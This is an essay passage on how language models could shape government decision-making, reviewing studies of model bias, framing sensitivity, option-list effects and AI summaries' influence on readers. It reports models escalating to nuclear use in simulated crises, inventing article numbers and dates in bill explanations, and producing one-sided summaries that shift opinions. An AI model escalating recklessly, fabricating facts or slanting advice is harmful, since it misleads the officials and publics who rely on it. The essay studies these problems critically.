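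The drawback is that a model adapted to past memos will tend to propose options that past staffs considered respectable. It might bring back a forgotten option from 1988 and still miss one that nobody ever put in a memo. Jensen and Macias offer no test results, so their argument rests on what such a system could do.

There is some evidence that models help individual drafters. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3 as a skeptic, told Henley that some of the AI's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a solid starting point, though this is one participant's impression in an official article. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI help improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

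The same could happen with options. Suppose five departments each think of two responses to the closed strait, giving the leader eight distinct options. If all five then start using the same model, they might each submit the same four options. Each department's list would double, but the leader would have four options instead of eight. The model would therefore make things worse in a slow crisis, when all five departments can contribute, but better at three in the morning, when the only person available is a duty officer who can think of two options.

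## Which options a model recommends

Suppose the duty officer has four possible responses to the closed strait and asks the model which is best. The answer depends on the cables, as it should, but also on the order of the options, the wording of the question, and what the training texts usually said about escorts. Researchers measure the effect of each factor by changing it and keeping the others the same.

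### The same strategy for every company

The best-known test of this kind is Romasanta, Thomas and Levina's (2026) *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, which put seven standard management dilemmas to seven models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Each dilemma had two opposed answers, and the model had to pick one. The choices included whether to sell something distinctive or compete on price, whether to use technology to help workers or replace them, and whether to favor long-term or short-term results. The researchers ran each model 50 times.

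Nearly every model favored making distinctive products, helping workers and focusing on the long term. The models differed substantially only on whether a company should explore new markets or make the most of its existing ones.

The researchers then tried to shift ChatGPT's choices in more than 15,000 trials. They told it that it was the manager, asked for pros and cons, promised a reward for success, and swapped the order of the options. On distinctive products and on helping workers, these changes lowered the share of usual answers by less than 2%, if at all. On the other five dilemmas, the answers generally moved by 22%, sometimes toward the usual choice and sometimes away from it. Most of this came from swapping the order of the options, which made the usual answer 19% less likely.

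In more than 15,000 further trials, ChatGPT also received a description of the company, such as a tech startup, a bank or a nonprofit, ranging from one line to a detailed account. This moved the answers by 11% on average, again in both directions. The 11% and the 19% for option order may not cover the same dilemmas, and the article's text does not specify whether they are percentages or percentage points. Even so, they suggest that ChatGPT's advice depended at least as much on which option came first as on which company it was advising.

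Rogelberg (2026) writes in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that 15,000 simulations covered all seven models, but they used only ChatGPT. Details about the company might change Claude's or Gemini's answers more than ChatGPT's.

When ChatGPT didn't have to choose between two options, it often recommended doing both. Romasanta and colleagues call this the "hybrid trap", because a company that tries to be both the cheapest and the most distinctive may end up as neither. In foreign policy, combining options is often sensible. For example, a government can send escorts while its diplomats talk. But a memo can also sound balanced while recommending options that contradict each other, such as threatening to reopen the strait by force and promising never to use force.

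### Bias or good general advice

A strong preference for one answer isn't necessarily a bias, though Romasanta and colleagues treat it as one and treat an even split between the two answers as neutral. A doctor who tells every smoker to stop isn't biased, and selling something distinctive may be the better strategy for most companies. Suppose it is right for 70 companies out of 100. A model that always recommends it gives good advice to 70 of them, while a model that picks at random, and so looks neutral, gives good advice to only about 50.

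But the other 30 companies get bad advice. Romasanta and colleagues cite Walmart and Costco, which built their businesses on low costs. A leader deciding for one company, or in one crisis, needs to know whether it is an exception.

A leader learns little from a recommendation that hardly varies. Suppose a leader thinks there is a 50% chance that escorts are the best response to a crisis, and the model recommends escorts in 95% of the crises where they are best and 90% of those where they are not. A memo recommending escorts should then raise the leader's estimate only to 95 / (95 + 90), or about 51%. If the model recommended escorts in only 30% of the crises where they were not best, the same memo should raise the estimate to 76%.

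The business study doesn't show how often the models were wrong, because nobody established which strategy suited each company. No managers or consultants answered the same questions for comparison. The article compares the models to a newly graduated MBA only as a figure of speech. Real graduates may well favor the same strategies, having read many of the same articles.

Researchers need to compare a model's recommendations with something outside the model to tell a bias from good general advice. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) uses official records to make this comparison for one preference, models' tendency to favor AI. The researchers published the study in January and later revised it with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. All three experiments used the same 11 models.

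In one experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues asked for the top five investments, fields of study, careers or startup ideas, using 100 requests that never mentioned AI. About 75% of the lists included something related to AI, usually in first place (average rank 1.23). They don't count this as bias because nobody knows how often AI belongs on such a list. Asking for the best options "right now" also invites fashionable answers.

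For the next experiment, the researchers used US government records of 2,004 jobs, half in AI and half in closely matched work. The models estimated each salary from details such as the job title, occupation, location and industry. On average, they overestimated the AI salaries by 11% and the others by 3.5%. When the researchers changed only the title, the AI title raised the estimate by about 10%, although the records showed that the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7% more.

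The records give a standard wage for the type of job, which may differ from what the employer pays. If employers pay AI specialists further above that standard than they pay other staff, some of what looks like clear exaggeration here is accurate.

The last experiment avoids this problem by having the models estimate how many degrees and certificates US programs had awarded in a year. Relative to the real numbers, their estimates were about 28% higher for AI programs than for similar programs in computing (95% confidence interval 13 to 46%). The difference was only about 15% among programs with a record from the year before, which gives the model a good starting point. All 11 models leaned toward AI in both experiments that used records.

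This is better evidence of bias than the business study, though it concerns estimates rather than decisions. If a ministry asks a model whether to spend money on an AI warning system or on more translators, overestimating what AI programs achieve could lead the model to favor the warning system. Trabelsi and colleagues did not test such choices, and they turned off or minimized the models' reasoning where they could, which an office probably would not do.

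### Force, threats and concessions

Tests of foreign policy advice can show how models differ and what changes their answers, but not which model is right, because a situation such as a naval crisis has no established correct response to compare the answers with.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tests seven models on 400 short scenarios. CSIS, the think tank behind the proposal for an AI-assisted National Security Council, ran the project with the data company Scale AI. The researchers put different countries into the same scenarios, which produced 66,473 questions. In one scenario, a country that has declared a border treaty void can either accept that the treaty settles the matter or rush in troops to occupy the disputed area.

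When given only two options in a crisis, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. The pattern was much the same when Jensen and colleagues used only scenarios that applied to all five countries. Military strength doesn't explain the pattern well, since Britain is weaker than China or Russia. The researchers suspect that the type of government matters, perhaps because of how the training texts describe democracies and autocracies at war, but they did not test this.

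The number of options on the list also affected the recommendations. When the researchers added threatening force as an option between using force and holding back in some scenarios, Gemini mostly chose the threat and no longer stood out as a forceful model. In scenarios about intervening abroad, all the models recommended a large intervention less often when a smaller one was available. Staff can therefore change what a model recommends by adding or removing a middle option, even if the facts and the question stay the same.

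GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the more restrained models. All seven date from 2024 and now have successors, so the ranking is out of date. But if models still differ this much, a ministry that changes suppliers could start receiving more forceful memos even though no one decided on a more forceful policy.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, in 21 simulated nuclear crises totalling 329 turns. In each game, two models (or two copies of one) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn, both chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. The table shows how often each model reached three levels.

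| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

These percentages are based on only 14 appearances by each model, so the last column represents one case of all-out war for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, while GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step both times, which a simulated accident then raised to the maximum.

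GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of the six games it played without a deadline and in all eight it played with one. Its win rate rose from zero to 75% with a deadline. Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

The list of options included eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender. No model chose any of them in about 650 moves, even when losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which happened 45 times.

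A model's behavior in a game is weak evidence that it would give reckless advice in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a 2024 study of eight model-driven agents, distinguishes between models that advise people and models with authority to act on their own. Payne's models had that authority. They were also playing assigned roles, and the instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Some scenarios included a warning that the country could lose its allies if it backed down, which makes a concession a bad move in the game. A model that plays such a leader aggressively may still write a cautious memo for an aide who asks for balanced advice.

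Payne did not have people play the same game, but he cites a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China crisis. Jensen and colleagues, however, cite a wargame study in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation. It is therefore unclear whether a model would generally recommend more force than a human adviser.

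An office that tested GPT-5.2 only on exercises without deadlines would see a cautious adviser and might trust it in an emergency, when its answers could be quite different. In Payne's games, eight small concessions were always available, and the models never used them. A leader therefore can't assume that a model gave a small concession fair consideration just because it could have recommended it.

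### How the question changes the answer

The officer's own wording can matter more than anything in the cables. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) gave 82 models two wordings of a choice in which every living person must pick A or B. The first wording said that those who pick A survive, and those who pick B die if less than half of all people pick B. The second started with the group's choice, saying that if most people pick A, those who picked B die, and if most pick B, everyone survives.

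Both wordings have the same rules, except that the second doesn't cover an exact tie. Picking A is always safe, and picking B is safe only if enough others pick it too. Each model answered each wording 20 times, for 1,640 answers per wording. The models picked B in 4.3% of answers to the first wording and 68.8% of answers to the second.

People could argue for either choice, since A protects the person choosing and B protects others who pick B. But if a model switches between them when only the wording changes, its recommendation does not reflect a considered view of the problem.

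The first wording states outright that A is safe but leaves the reader to work out that everyone can survive if most people pick B. The second does the reverse. A memo about joint escorts could likewise state that countries that stay out will keep their ships safe, while those that join will lose ships if fewer than half take part. Or it could state that if most countries join, everyone's ships will be safe, but if most stay out, those that joined will lose ships. Wang and Zhang's results suggest that a model could recommend staying out after reading the first memo and joining after reading the second.

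The effect varied between developers. Mistral's three models went from never picking B to always picking it, while DeepSeek's three models went only from picking it 25% of the time to 35%. The test covers just one unusual problem with single-letter answers, so it can't show how large the effect would be for a long memo.

Psychologists have known for decades that wording also affects how people choose between a safe option and a gamble. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave such choices to models and students in October and November 2026. One scenario was a disease outbreak that threatened 600 people. In one version, the safe program would save 200 people for certain, while the risky one had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody. On average, both would save 200. The other version described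 the safe program's same result as a loss, with 400 people certain to die. The remaining scenarios concerned a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire.

In some runs, the researchers gave the model no further information, and in others they let it open two to four of seven cards with details such as cost, timing and reliability. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option when the text described gains.

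| Model | No cards | Up to 2 cards | Up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

The gap was usually smaller when the models had more to read, which is encouraging for offices that supply full cables, but it didn't disappear. For GPT-4o-mini, it was larger with four cards than with none. Most of the details on the cards also counted against the gamble, so the models may have moved toward the safe option because of those details, not because the wording mattered less.

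When they opened no more than one card, the 198 students chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. This gap of about 19 points is smaller than any of the models' gaps without cards, but the gaps aren't comparable. The students always saw the outbreak and the fund as gains and then the storm and the fire as losses, so the topic or fatigue may explain part of their gap. The students who opened more cards showed no clear gap, but they had chosen how much to read. The study doesn't show whether people or models are more sensitive to wording, and it included no officials.

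All six models are fairly old, and none reasons before answering. The researchers cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to descriptions of gains and losses. But reasoning made models' ideas more conventional in Parikh's test of single words. An office might therefore get better results by turning reasoning off when asking for options and on when asking for a recommendation, though nobody in these studies tried that combination.

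Chandramouli and Gernand also describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which models gave advice on high-stakes questions, a task closer to writing a briefing. In about a third of the matched sets, the type of recommendation changed depending on whether the same probability was stated as a gain or a loss. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer, and few turned a yes into a no. They could still matter, because leaders often wait when they are told that "the evidence is unclear."

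A question can also reveal which answer the officer hopes for, and models tend to give that answer. A model is likely to answer "Should we send escorts to show that we stand by our allies?" differently from "Should we risk our sailors to protect other countries' ships?"

### Reasons the model makes up

When a model recommends an option in a memo, it also writes the reasons. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, asked six models for the most likely official explanation of each of 15 Romanian bills. Each model explained every bill five times, producing 450 explanations in total. Another AI model compared these with the real memoranda that had accompanied the bills and scored them from 1 to 5.

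GPT-5-chat, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, while three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0. Across all models, bills that put European Union directives into Romanian law or changed procedures averaged 4.53, probably because their explanations follow a standard pattern. A bill that set aside money for a particular religious institution averaged 3.93. The models had no access to information about the local politics behind it, so they wrote a plausible general argument.

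Specific facts were less reliable than the arguments. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the right arguments but 4.09 for facts. Its errors included invented article numbers and wrong dates. A busy legislator may see competent arguments and assume the details are also right.

Lucau and Voicu conclude that ignorance of the context is a bigger danger to legislators than a steady political lean. This is plausible, but they did not measure political lean in these explanations, so they can't really compare the two. The scores are also rough, because the AI judge never gave less than 3 and longer answers tended to get higher scores. Lucau and Voicu both work for GuidingAI, an AI company.

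The task also encouraged made-up answers, because the models had to guess why someone had proposed a bill and weren't given the option of saying that the text didn't reveal the reason. The official memoranda may not contain the real reasons either, since politicians write them to win support.

Staff often ask models to justify a choice that a leader has already made. Suppose a minister has chosen escorts because of a promise to an ally, made in a phone call that no cable mentions. An aide asks a model to write the case for escorts, and it produces three good paragraphs about trade. At the next meeting, the finance ministry shows that the trade losses are small. Only the minister knows about the promise, so the other officials conclude that the case for escorts no longer holds.

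## How the arrangement of options moves the person choosing

Even if the memo on the strait contains accurate facts, workable options and honest reasons, its arrangement can affect what the leader picks. People often choose differently when the rest of the list changes, although the agenda-setter model assumes their preferences are fixed. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from students choosing consumer goods.

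### An extreme option that makes the middle look moderate

In *Choice in Context* (1992), Simonson and Tversky asked 106 people to choose between two Minolta cameras from a store catalog. Another 115 chose among those two and a much more expensive one.

| Camera | Share with two on the list | Share with three on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Better, $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
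| Top model, $469.99 | not offered | 21% |

After the top model was added, the basic camera lost more than half its buyers. Among people who chose one of the two original cameras, the share choosing the $240 one rose from 50% to 72%. People who want the top model probably care about quality, so most of them would presumably choose the $240 camera if the top model weren't available. If all of them did, adding the top model would have cut the $240 camera's share from 50% to 29% and left the basic camera's share at 50%.

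Simonson and Tversky think this happens because people compare the options with each other and give disadvantages more weight than advantages. The basic camera has a large disadvantage in quality compared with the top model, which has a large disadvantage in price. The middle camera has only small disadvantages compared with either.

Simonson and Tversky got the same result when they repeated the experiment with people who had first looked at five cameras, including all three on the longer list. So the effect doesn't come from shoppers sensibly treating the expensive camera as new information about what a good camera costs.

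The extreme option doesn't have to be available. The article reports an earlier experiment by Simonson in which people chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours and one that lasted 14 but was more likely to corrode. 43% chose the 14-hour battery. The share was 60% when the list also showed a 16-hour battery, marked as unavailable, with a still higher risk of corrosion. A memo that mentions a bombing campaign only to say that the lawyers have ruled it out might still make escorts look moderate.

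People don't always settle on the middle option, though. Adding a top cassette player at $149.99 cut the cheapest player's share from 45% to 9%, but 43% of people chose the top model, nearly as many as chose the middle one. Simonson and Tversky found this pattern for several products: people avoided the lowest quality but not the highest price. They suggest, but did not test, that quality is the purpose of a purchase and price only the means. If leaders in a crisis likewise treat success as the purpose and risk as the means, a list of three responses would steer them away from the one least likely to succeed but not from the most dangerous one.

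### Inferior neighbors, defaults, wording and order

Adding an inferior option can also make a similar but better one more popular. Simonson and Tversky offered 106 people a choice between $6 and an elegant Cross pen, and 36% wanted the pen. Another 115 people could also choose a second, unattractive pen. Only 2% took it, but the share choosing the Cross pen rose to 46%. Marketing researchers call the unattractive pen a decoy. In a memo on the strait, the decoy might be a plan for escorts without air cover, listed next to the plan for escorts with it. The comparison gives the reader an easy reason to prefer the plan with air cover, even though it doesn't show whether escorts are better than rerouting.

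This result is weaker than the one for cameras. The 10-point rise in the pen's share could fairly easily be chance (p < .10), although participants had a reason to take the choice seriously, since 10% of them received what they chose. Marketing researchers later repeated the few experiments that had found the decoy effect with realistic products, including two of Simonson and Tversky's, and could not reproduce any of the results. Decoys work more reliably when people see options as bare numbers, such as a price and a quality score. A memo that rates each option from 1 to 5 for risk and effectiveness is more like those numeric experiments than like a choice between real pens.

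A default is the option that takes effect if the chooser does nothing. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to sign up, 42% agreed, while 82% of those who were donors unless they declined stayed donors, although declining took only a click. Military staffs do something similar when they tell a superior what they will do "unless otherwise directed". A memo stating that escorts will sail at six o'clock unless the leader objects makes the drafter's proposal the default.

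Describing an option in terms of gains or losses can change how many people choose it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1981 with the outbreak problem, a classic experiment that researchers have since given to language models. 72% of students chose the safe program when the text stated how many people it would save, and 22% chose it when the text stated how many would die.

Some of the evidence that order affects choices comes from real elections. California draws a random alphabet to decide the order of names on the ballot, so a candidate's position doesn't depend on their popularity. Marc Meredith and Yuval Salant found that the first candidate listed in city council and school board elections won four to five percentage points more often than expected if order had no effect. The effect on a president could be much smaller, because a president can read all three options on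 a page, while local voters may know nothing about most of the names.

Options people saw earlier can also affect their choice. Simonson and Tversky had about 100 people choose between gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or music. In the first three choices, an extra coupon meant giving up $5 in cash for half of the people and $15 for the other half. Everyone then made the same two choices, in which an extra coupon meant giving up $10. The gift with more cash was chosen 73% of the time by people who had started with the $5 trade-off and 47% of the time by those who had started with the $15 one. Similarly, a leader who has spent the morning on plans that would lose ten ships may be more willing in the afternoon to accept one that would lose two.

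### Whether politicians resist

Politicians make consequential choices for a living and know that other people try to steer them, which might protect them from the effects seen in students. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) tested this by giving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same problems as ordinary citizens. The results below come from the *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

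| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Risky program in the outbreak problem, described as lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Same program, described as deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Plan with 3% growth and a 3% deficit, presented as current policy | 69% | 68% |
| Same plan, presented as the alternative | 34% | 40% |
| Extending a loan program that had lost $50 million | 86% | 72% |
| Extending a loan program that had lost $200 million | 81% | 70% |

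Researchers gave the outbreak problem to 154 politicians in 2014. Describing the options by deaths instead of lives saved made the politicians 39 percentage points more likely to choose the risky option, compared with 35 points for citizens. The effect was large in Belgium and Canada. In Israel it was smaller and could have been due to chance, but only 29 Israeli politicians took part.

A year later, 377 politicians chose between two economic plans, one with 3% growth and a 3% deficit and the other with 5% growth and a 5% deficit. The researchers varied which plan they called the status quo. This label changed the share choosing the first plan by 35 points among politicians and 28 among citizens. The equivalent in a memo would be to present escorts as "continuing our policy of protecting shipping" instead of as a new deployment.

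Sheffer and colleagues conclude that politicians are at least as prone to these errors as other people, and more so in some cases. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain for status quo bias, because politicians kept the current plan 67% of the time and citizens 64%, with overlapping margins of error.

The loan problem was meant to test whether past losses make people keep spending. A department had not recovered all of a $500 million investment and wanted another $100 million to recover the rest. Politicians agreed more often than citizens, which Sheffer and colleagues interpreted as a stronger reluctance to give up on past spending. But a loss of $200 million produced no more support than a loss of $50 million, as it should have if past losses were driving the choice. Politicians may instead have had more trust than citizens in the department's forecast that the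 extra money would pay for itself.

Reminding politicians that they would have to answer for their choice had no significant overall effect on what they chose in any of these three problems. In the loan problem, for example, the reminder told some politicians that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking for their position. Comparing politicians only with citizens of similar age and gender also changed the results little.

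However, Jona Linde and Barbara Vis tested Dutch members of parliament in 2017 and found that they departed from consistent choice in the same direction as other people, though somewhat less. In 2022, Joshua Kertzer pooled 162 comparisons of how political elites and the public responded to the same experimental change, and concluded that scholars had overstated the differences between the two groups.

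Most of the politicians in Sheffer and colleagues' study were ordinary legislators responding alone to hypothetical problems. A head of government has advisers who may point out that a plan sounds good only because of its wording. The study didn't test the effects of extreme options, decoys or the order of options, so the evidence that experienced leaders prefer the middle of a list comes mainly from what officials have written and told reporters.

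### Lists that presidents received

Henry Kissinger writes in *White House Years* (1979), his memoir of Nixon's first term, that officials who wanted a particular decision would give the president only one real option and put it in the middle, where it was easy to find. He joked that the typical choice was between nuclear war, present policy and surrender.

Kissinger's joke shows that a senior insider thought drafters put absurd options beside present policy on purpose, and that the trick was familiar enough to joke about. It doesn't show how often they did it or whether any president chose differently as a result. Kissinger also had an interest in the story, since he was complaining about departments whose influence he wanted to reduce, while his own staff prepared the president's papers. In the camera experiment, one in five people bought the expensive camera, so it was a real alternative.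 In Kissinger's joke, the other two options are absurd, so the president can only accept or refuse present policy, like a voter facing a single proposal in a school referendum.

In January 2020, a US drone strike killed Qassem Soleimani, Iran's most powerful commander. According to a New York Times report that Firstpost reprinted that month, Pentagon officials had put the killing on President Trump's list of options mainly to make the others seem reasonable, and did not expect him to choose it. Trump received the list after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor on December 27. On December 28, he rejected the Soleimani option and chose airstrikes on an Iranian-backed militia. A few days later, he saw television footage of demonstrators storming the US embassy in Baghdad. On January 2 he authorized the killing, which stunned top Pentagon officials.

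The Day's *National security advisers didn't expect Trump to order attack on Soleimani* (2020) also cites an unnamed official who called the choice unexpected. It reports that the killing was one of several follow-up steps on a briefing slide and that hawkish advisers encouraged Trump to choose it. A spokeswoman for General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that some press characterizations were false but did not specify which.

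General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the Middle East, later gave an account that fits poorly with the idea that striking Soleimani was a throwaway option. As The Jerusalem Post summarizes it, his team recommended four logistics sites and three people, including Soleimani, as targets. McKenzie preferred the logistics sites because he feared Iranian retaliation, but he decided not to advise against striking Soleimani. He also says he recommended only targets in Iraq and Syria, while the Times reported that Trump's list included Iranian ships and missile facilities. Perhaps someone in Washington added those, or one of the accounts is wrong.

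Both versions could be partly true. A commander may seriously propose a target, and an official in Washington may leave it on the slide because it makes the airstrikes look restrained. Each side also had a reason to favor its own version. The officials who spoke in January 2020 were alarmed about retaliation and may have wanted to distance themselves from the decision. McKenzie said in an interview for PBS's *The Melting Point* that the United States was better off with Soleimani dead.

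The effect on Trump is just as hard to establish. He first chose the airstrikes, as one would expect if the extreme option had made them look moderate. But Defense Secretary Mark Esper had recommended them anyway, according to a summary of his memoir in the Iran Times. The same summary says that Trump had wanted the harshest option in an earlier discussion of Iran, until Esper and Milley explained how many troops it would require. Officials who knew this had little reason to assume that he would avoid the most extreme option. The Soleimani plan also remained available after he turned it down, so he could still choose it when doing nothing looked worse to him after the embassy attack.

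Brookings' *Why did the Pentagon ever give Trump the option of killing Soleimani* argues that officials should not offer a president such an option. Leaving it out avoids the risk that the president picks something they included only for contrast. But it also means that officials decide for the president what counts as unreasonable, whereas the two previous presidents had been able to consider killing Soleimani and reject it.

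In the fall of 2009, Barack Obama objected to how the military had arranged his options for Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal, the US commander there, wanted about 40,000 more troops. The military's first list put this request between a force of roughly 10,000, mainly to train Afghan soldiers, and one of 85,000, which the United States could hardly have supplied. According to Bob Woodward's *Obama's Wars* (2010), Obama complained that he had really received only one option. A list in November had four, but he considered the largest and smallest unrealistic and the two in between, 40,000 and 30,000 to 35,000, nearly the same, so he asked for something else. Woodward also reports that Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had tried to keep a plan for 20,000 troops from reaching the White House.

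Woodward relied heavily on interviews with people who had taken sides in the debate. His book is good evidence that Obama felt boxed in, but weaker evidence that the generals meant to box him in. McChrystal may sincerely have believed that 40,000 troops was the smallest force that could carry out his strategy, and the Army's own guidelines for fighting insurgents could justify far more than 85,000.

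Obama finally sent 30,000 troops and asked allies for several thousand more, which brought the total close to the original middle option. His objections did change the schedule, so that troops would go in faster and start to leave in July 2011. The first list may have fixed 40,000 in everyone's mind, or a number in that range may have been the best answer. The review took about three months, and a president who had to respond to a closed strait by the next morning would not have that much time.

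### When a model arranges the list

A language model can produce a list like Kissinger's without any intent to favor the middle option. Many memos and planning guides offer a mild, a moderate and a strong response, so a model asked for three options is likely to do the same. If an office adapts a model to its archive, as the CSIS proposal for the National Security Council suggests, the training memos will include lists that officials rigged, and nothing will mark which options were filler. The effect on the reader doesn't depend on intent, as with the agenda-setter's proposals.

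A model's lack of intent takes away one of the leader's defenses. Obama could discount the option of sending 85,000 troops because he knew what his generals wanted. A leader who sees "declare a naval blockade" at the bottom of a model's list can't use the drafter's ambitions to judge whether the option is serious or just fills the third slot. The Pentagon was surprised when Trump chose to kill Soleimani, but it was able to do it within days. The model's blockade may have no plan behind it, and it may be that nobody has checked whether the navy has enough ships.

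Models also make it easy to rearrange a list. Three options can appear in six orders. With two wordings and three choices of which option to describe as current policy, there are 36 versions of the same memo, and a model can write them all in a few minutes. A staff member who wants escorts can pick the version that makes escorts look best, and every sentence in it will be true. This used to take skill and an evening's work. If the same model also recommends an option, the arrangement may influence the leader both directly and through the recommendation, because order and wording also affect what models recommend.

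The leader's office could use the same ability to test whether the arrangement matters. It might give eight advisers the memo, four with the outcomes worded as gains and four as losses, and see whether their advice differs. But eight people are too few for a reliable answer. If the wording affected them as strongly as it affected the politicians in the outbreak problem, about one time in five the four who read about losses would still be no more willing to take the risk than the other four. If the wording had no effect, the number willing to take the risk would still usually differ between the two groups. Showing the same reader both wordings, with "200 saved" and "400 dead" side by side, is more informative.

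None of these experiments on politicians used lists arranged by a model. Sheffer and colleagues interviewed politicians in 2014 and 2015, years before a model could write a usable memo, and gave them short texts written by researchers. The finding that politicians respond to wording and to the label "status quo" probably holds whoever writes the text. But the interviews could not show how often a model's list contains a lopsided comparison, or whether a minister with advisers in the room would notice one.

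## How people use AI-written summaries and advice when time is short

A slanted summary or lopsided option list does harm only if the reader goes along with it. Leaders could protect themselves by opening the sources, forming a view before they read, or discounting text that looks one-sided. Researchers have tested how well people do this with AI text and advice, but they haven't tested heads of government. Most participants were members of the public, many recruited online, and the rest included military cadets, civil servants and people in medical experiments. Nearly all of them decided alone, whereas a leader has staff who may catch or introduce errors.

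### What a one-sided summary does to its readers

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes an April 2025 experiment in which 2,004 US adults saw a mock page of search results on a disputed health topic, such as raw milk or fluoride in drinking water. Each page listed 12 results, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. About 1,600 participants also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from the same results, with instructions to emphasize only the benefits or only the harms. The summary therefore added no facts, and the same page included results that pointed the other way.

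The table shows how far the summaries moved readers toward the stance the summaries took, measured on six-point scales and compared with people who saw no summary. The figures in brackets are effect sizes (Cohen's d), which divide the difference by the standard deviation of the answers.

| What people rated | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 (0.25) | 0.40 (0.27) |
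| Intention to use it | 0.15 (0.09) | 0.35 (0.21) |
| Support for a related policy | 0.06 (0.04) | 0.34 (0.23) |

With an effect size of 0.25, the average reader of a favorable summary ended up with a more favorable attitude than about 60% of the people who saw no summary. If the summary had no effect, that figure would be 50%. The shift is small for one person, but it came from reading 100 words in a study that took most people less than five minutes.

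Only the summaries of harms clearly changed policy support. The effects of the benefit summaries on policy support and on intentions could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of summary could also be due to chance, so these results don't show that summaries of harms are more persuasive.

People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, even though the summary added 100 words. Xu and colleagues use this to rule out extra reading as the cause of the shift. It also suggests that the summary drew some attention from the results below it. A minister with five minutes for a briefing book would face the same trade-off between reading the summary and reading the rest.

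Summaries of benefits had more effect on people who knew little about the topic, and people who trusted AI were generally easier to sway. A foreign minister who has dealt with the strait for 20 years may therefore resist a slanted briefing better than one appointed last month. But summaries of harms had about the same effect whether or not people knew the topic, so experience may help less in a crisis, when briefings mostly describe dangers.

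The experiment had no human-written summaries for comparison, so a one-sided paragraph by a press officer might have changed opinions just as much. Participants also couldn't open the results to read more, and nobody checked whether their opinions had moved back a week later.

### Before or after the evidence

A leader usually reads the summary first and the cables later, if at all. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this order matters, using 278 US participants and four Amazon products. Participants imagined buying each product for a friend. They rated it after reading the seller's description, then read either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews themselves, and rated it again. Finally, they read whichever they had not yet seen and rated the product a third time.

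The researchers made favorable and unfavorable versions of each summary by reversing its judgments, so that a "fast" autofocus became "slow". Their estimates imply the following average shifts toward the summary's view on a five-point attitude scale.

| | Summary before the reviews | Summary after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unfavorable summary | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Favorable summary | 0.3 | 0.2 |

An unfavorable summary therefore had more than twice as much effect when it came first. Unfavorable summaries may have changed ratings more than favorable ones partly because sellers' descriptions are flattering, which leaves ratings more room to fall than to rise.

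The customer reviews influenced people about equally whether they came before or after the AI summary. When the two disagreed, people shifted more toward the reviews. Reading the underlying evidence can therefore correct a first impression from an AI summary, which helps leaders who have time to do it. But many people don't open the sources. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center analysis that found Google users were less likely to click on links when an AI summary appeared in the results.

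Placement mattered less in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes but did not detectably strengthen its effect on intentions or policy support. Readers can look at a single page in any order, so changing placement on it is a weaker test of order than showing people one source at a time.

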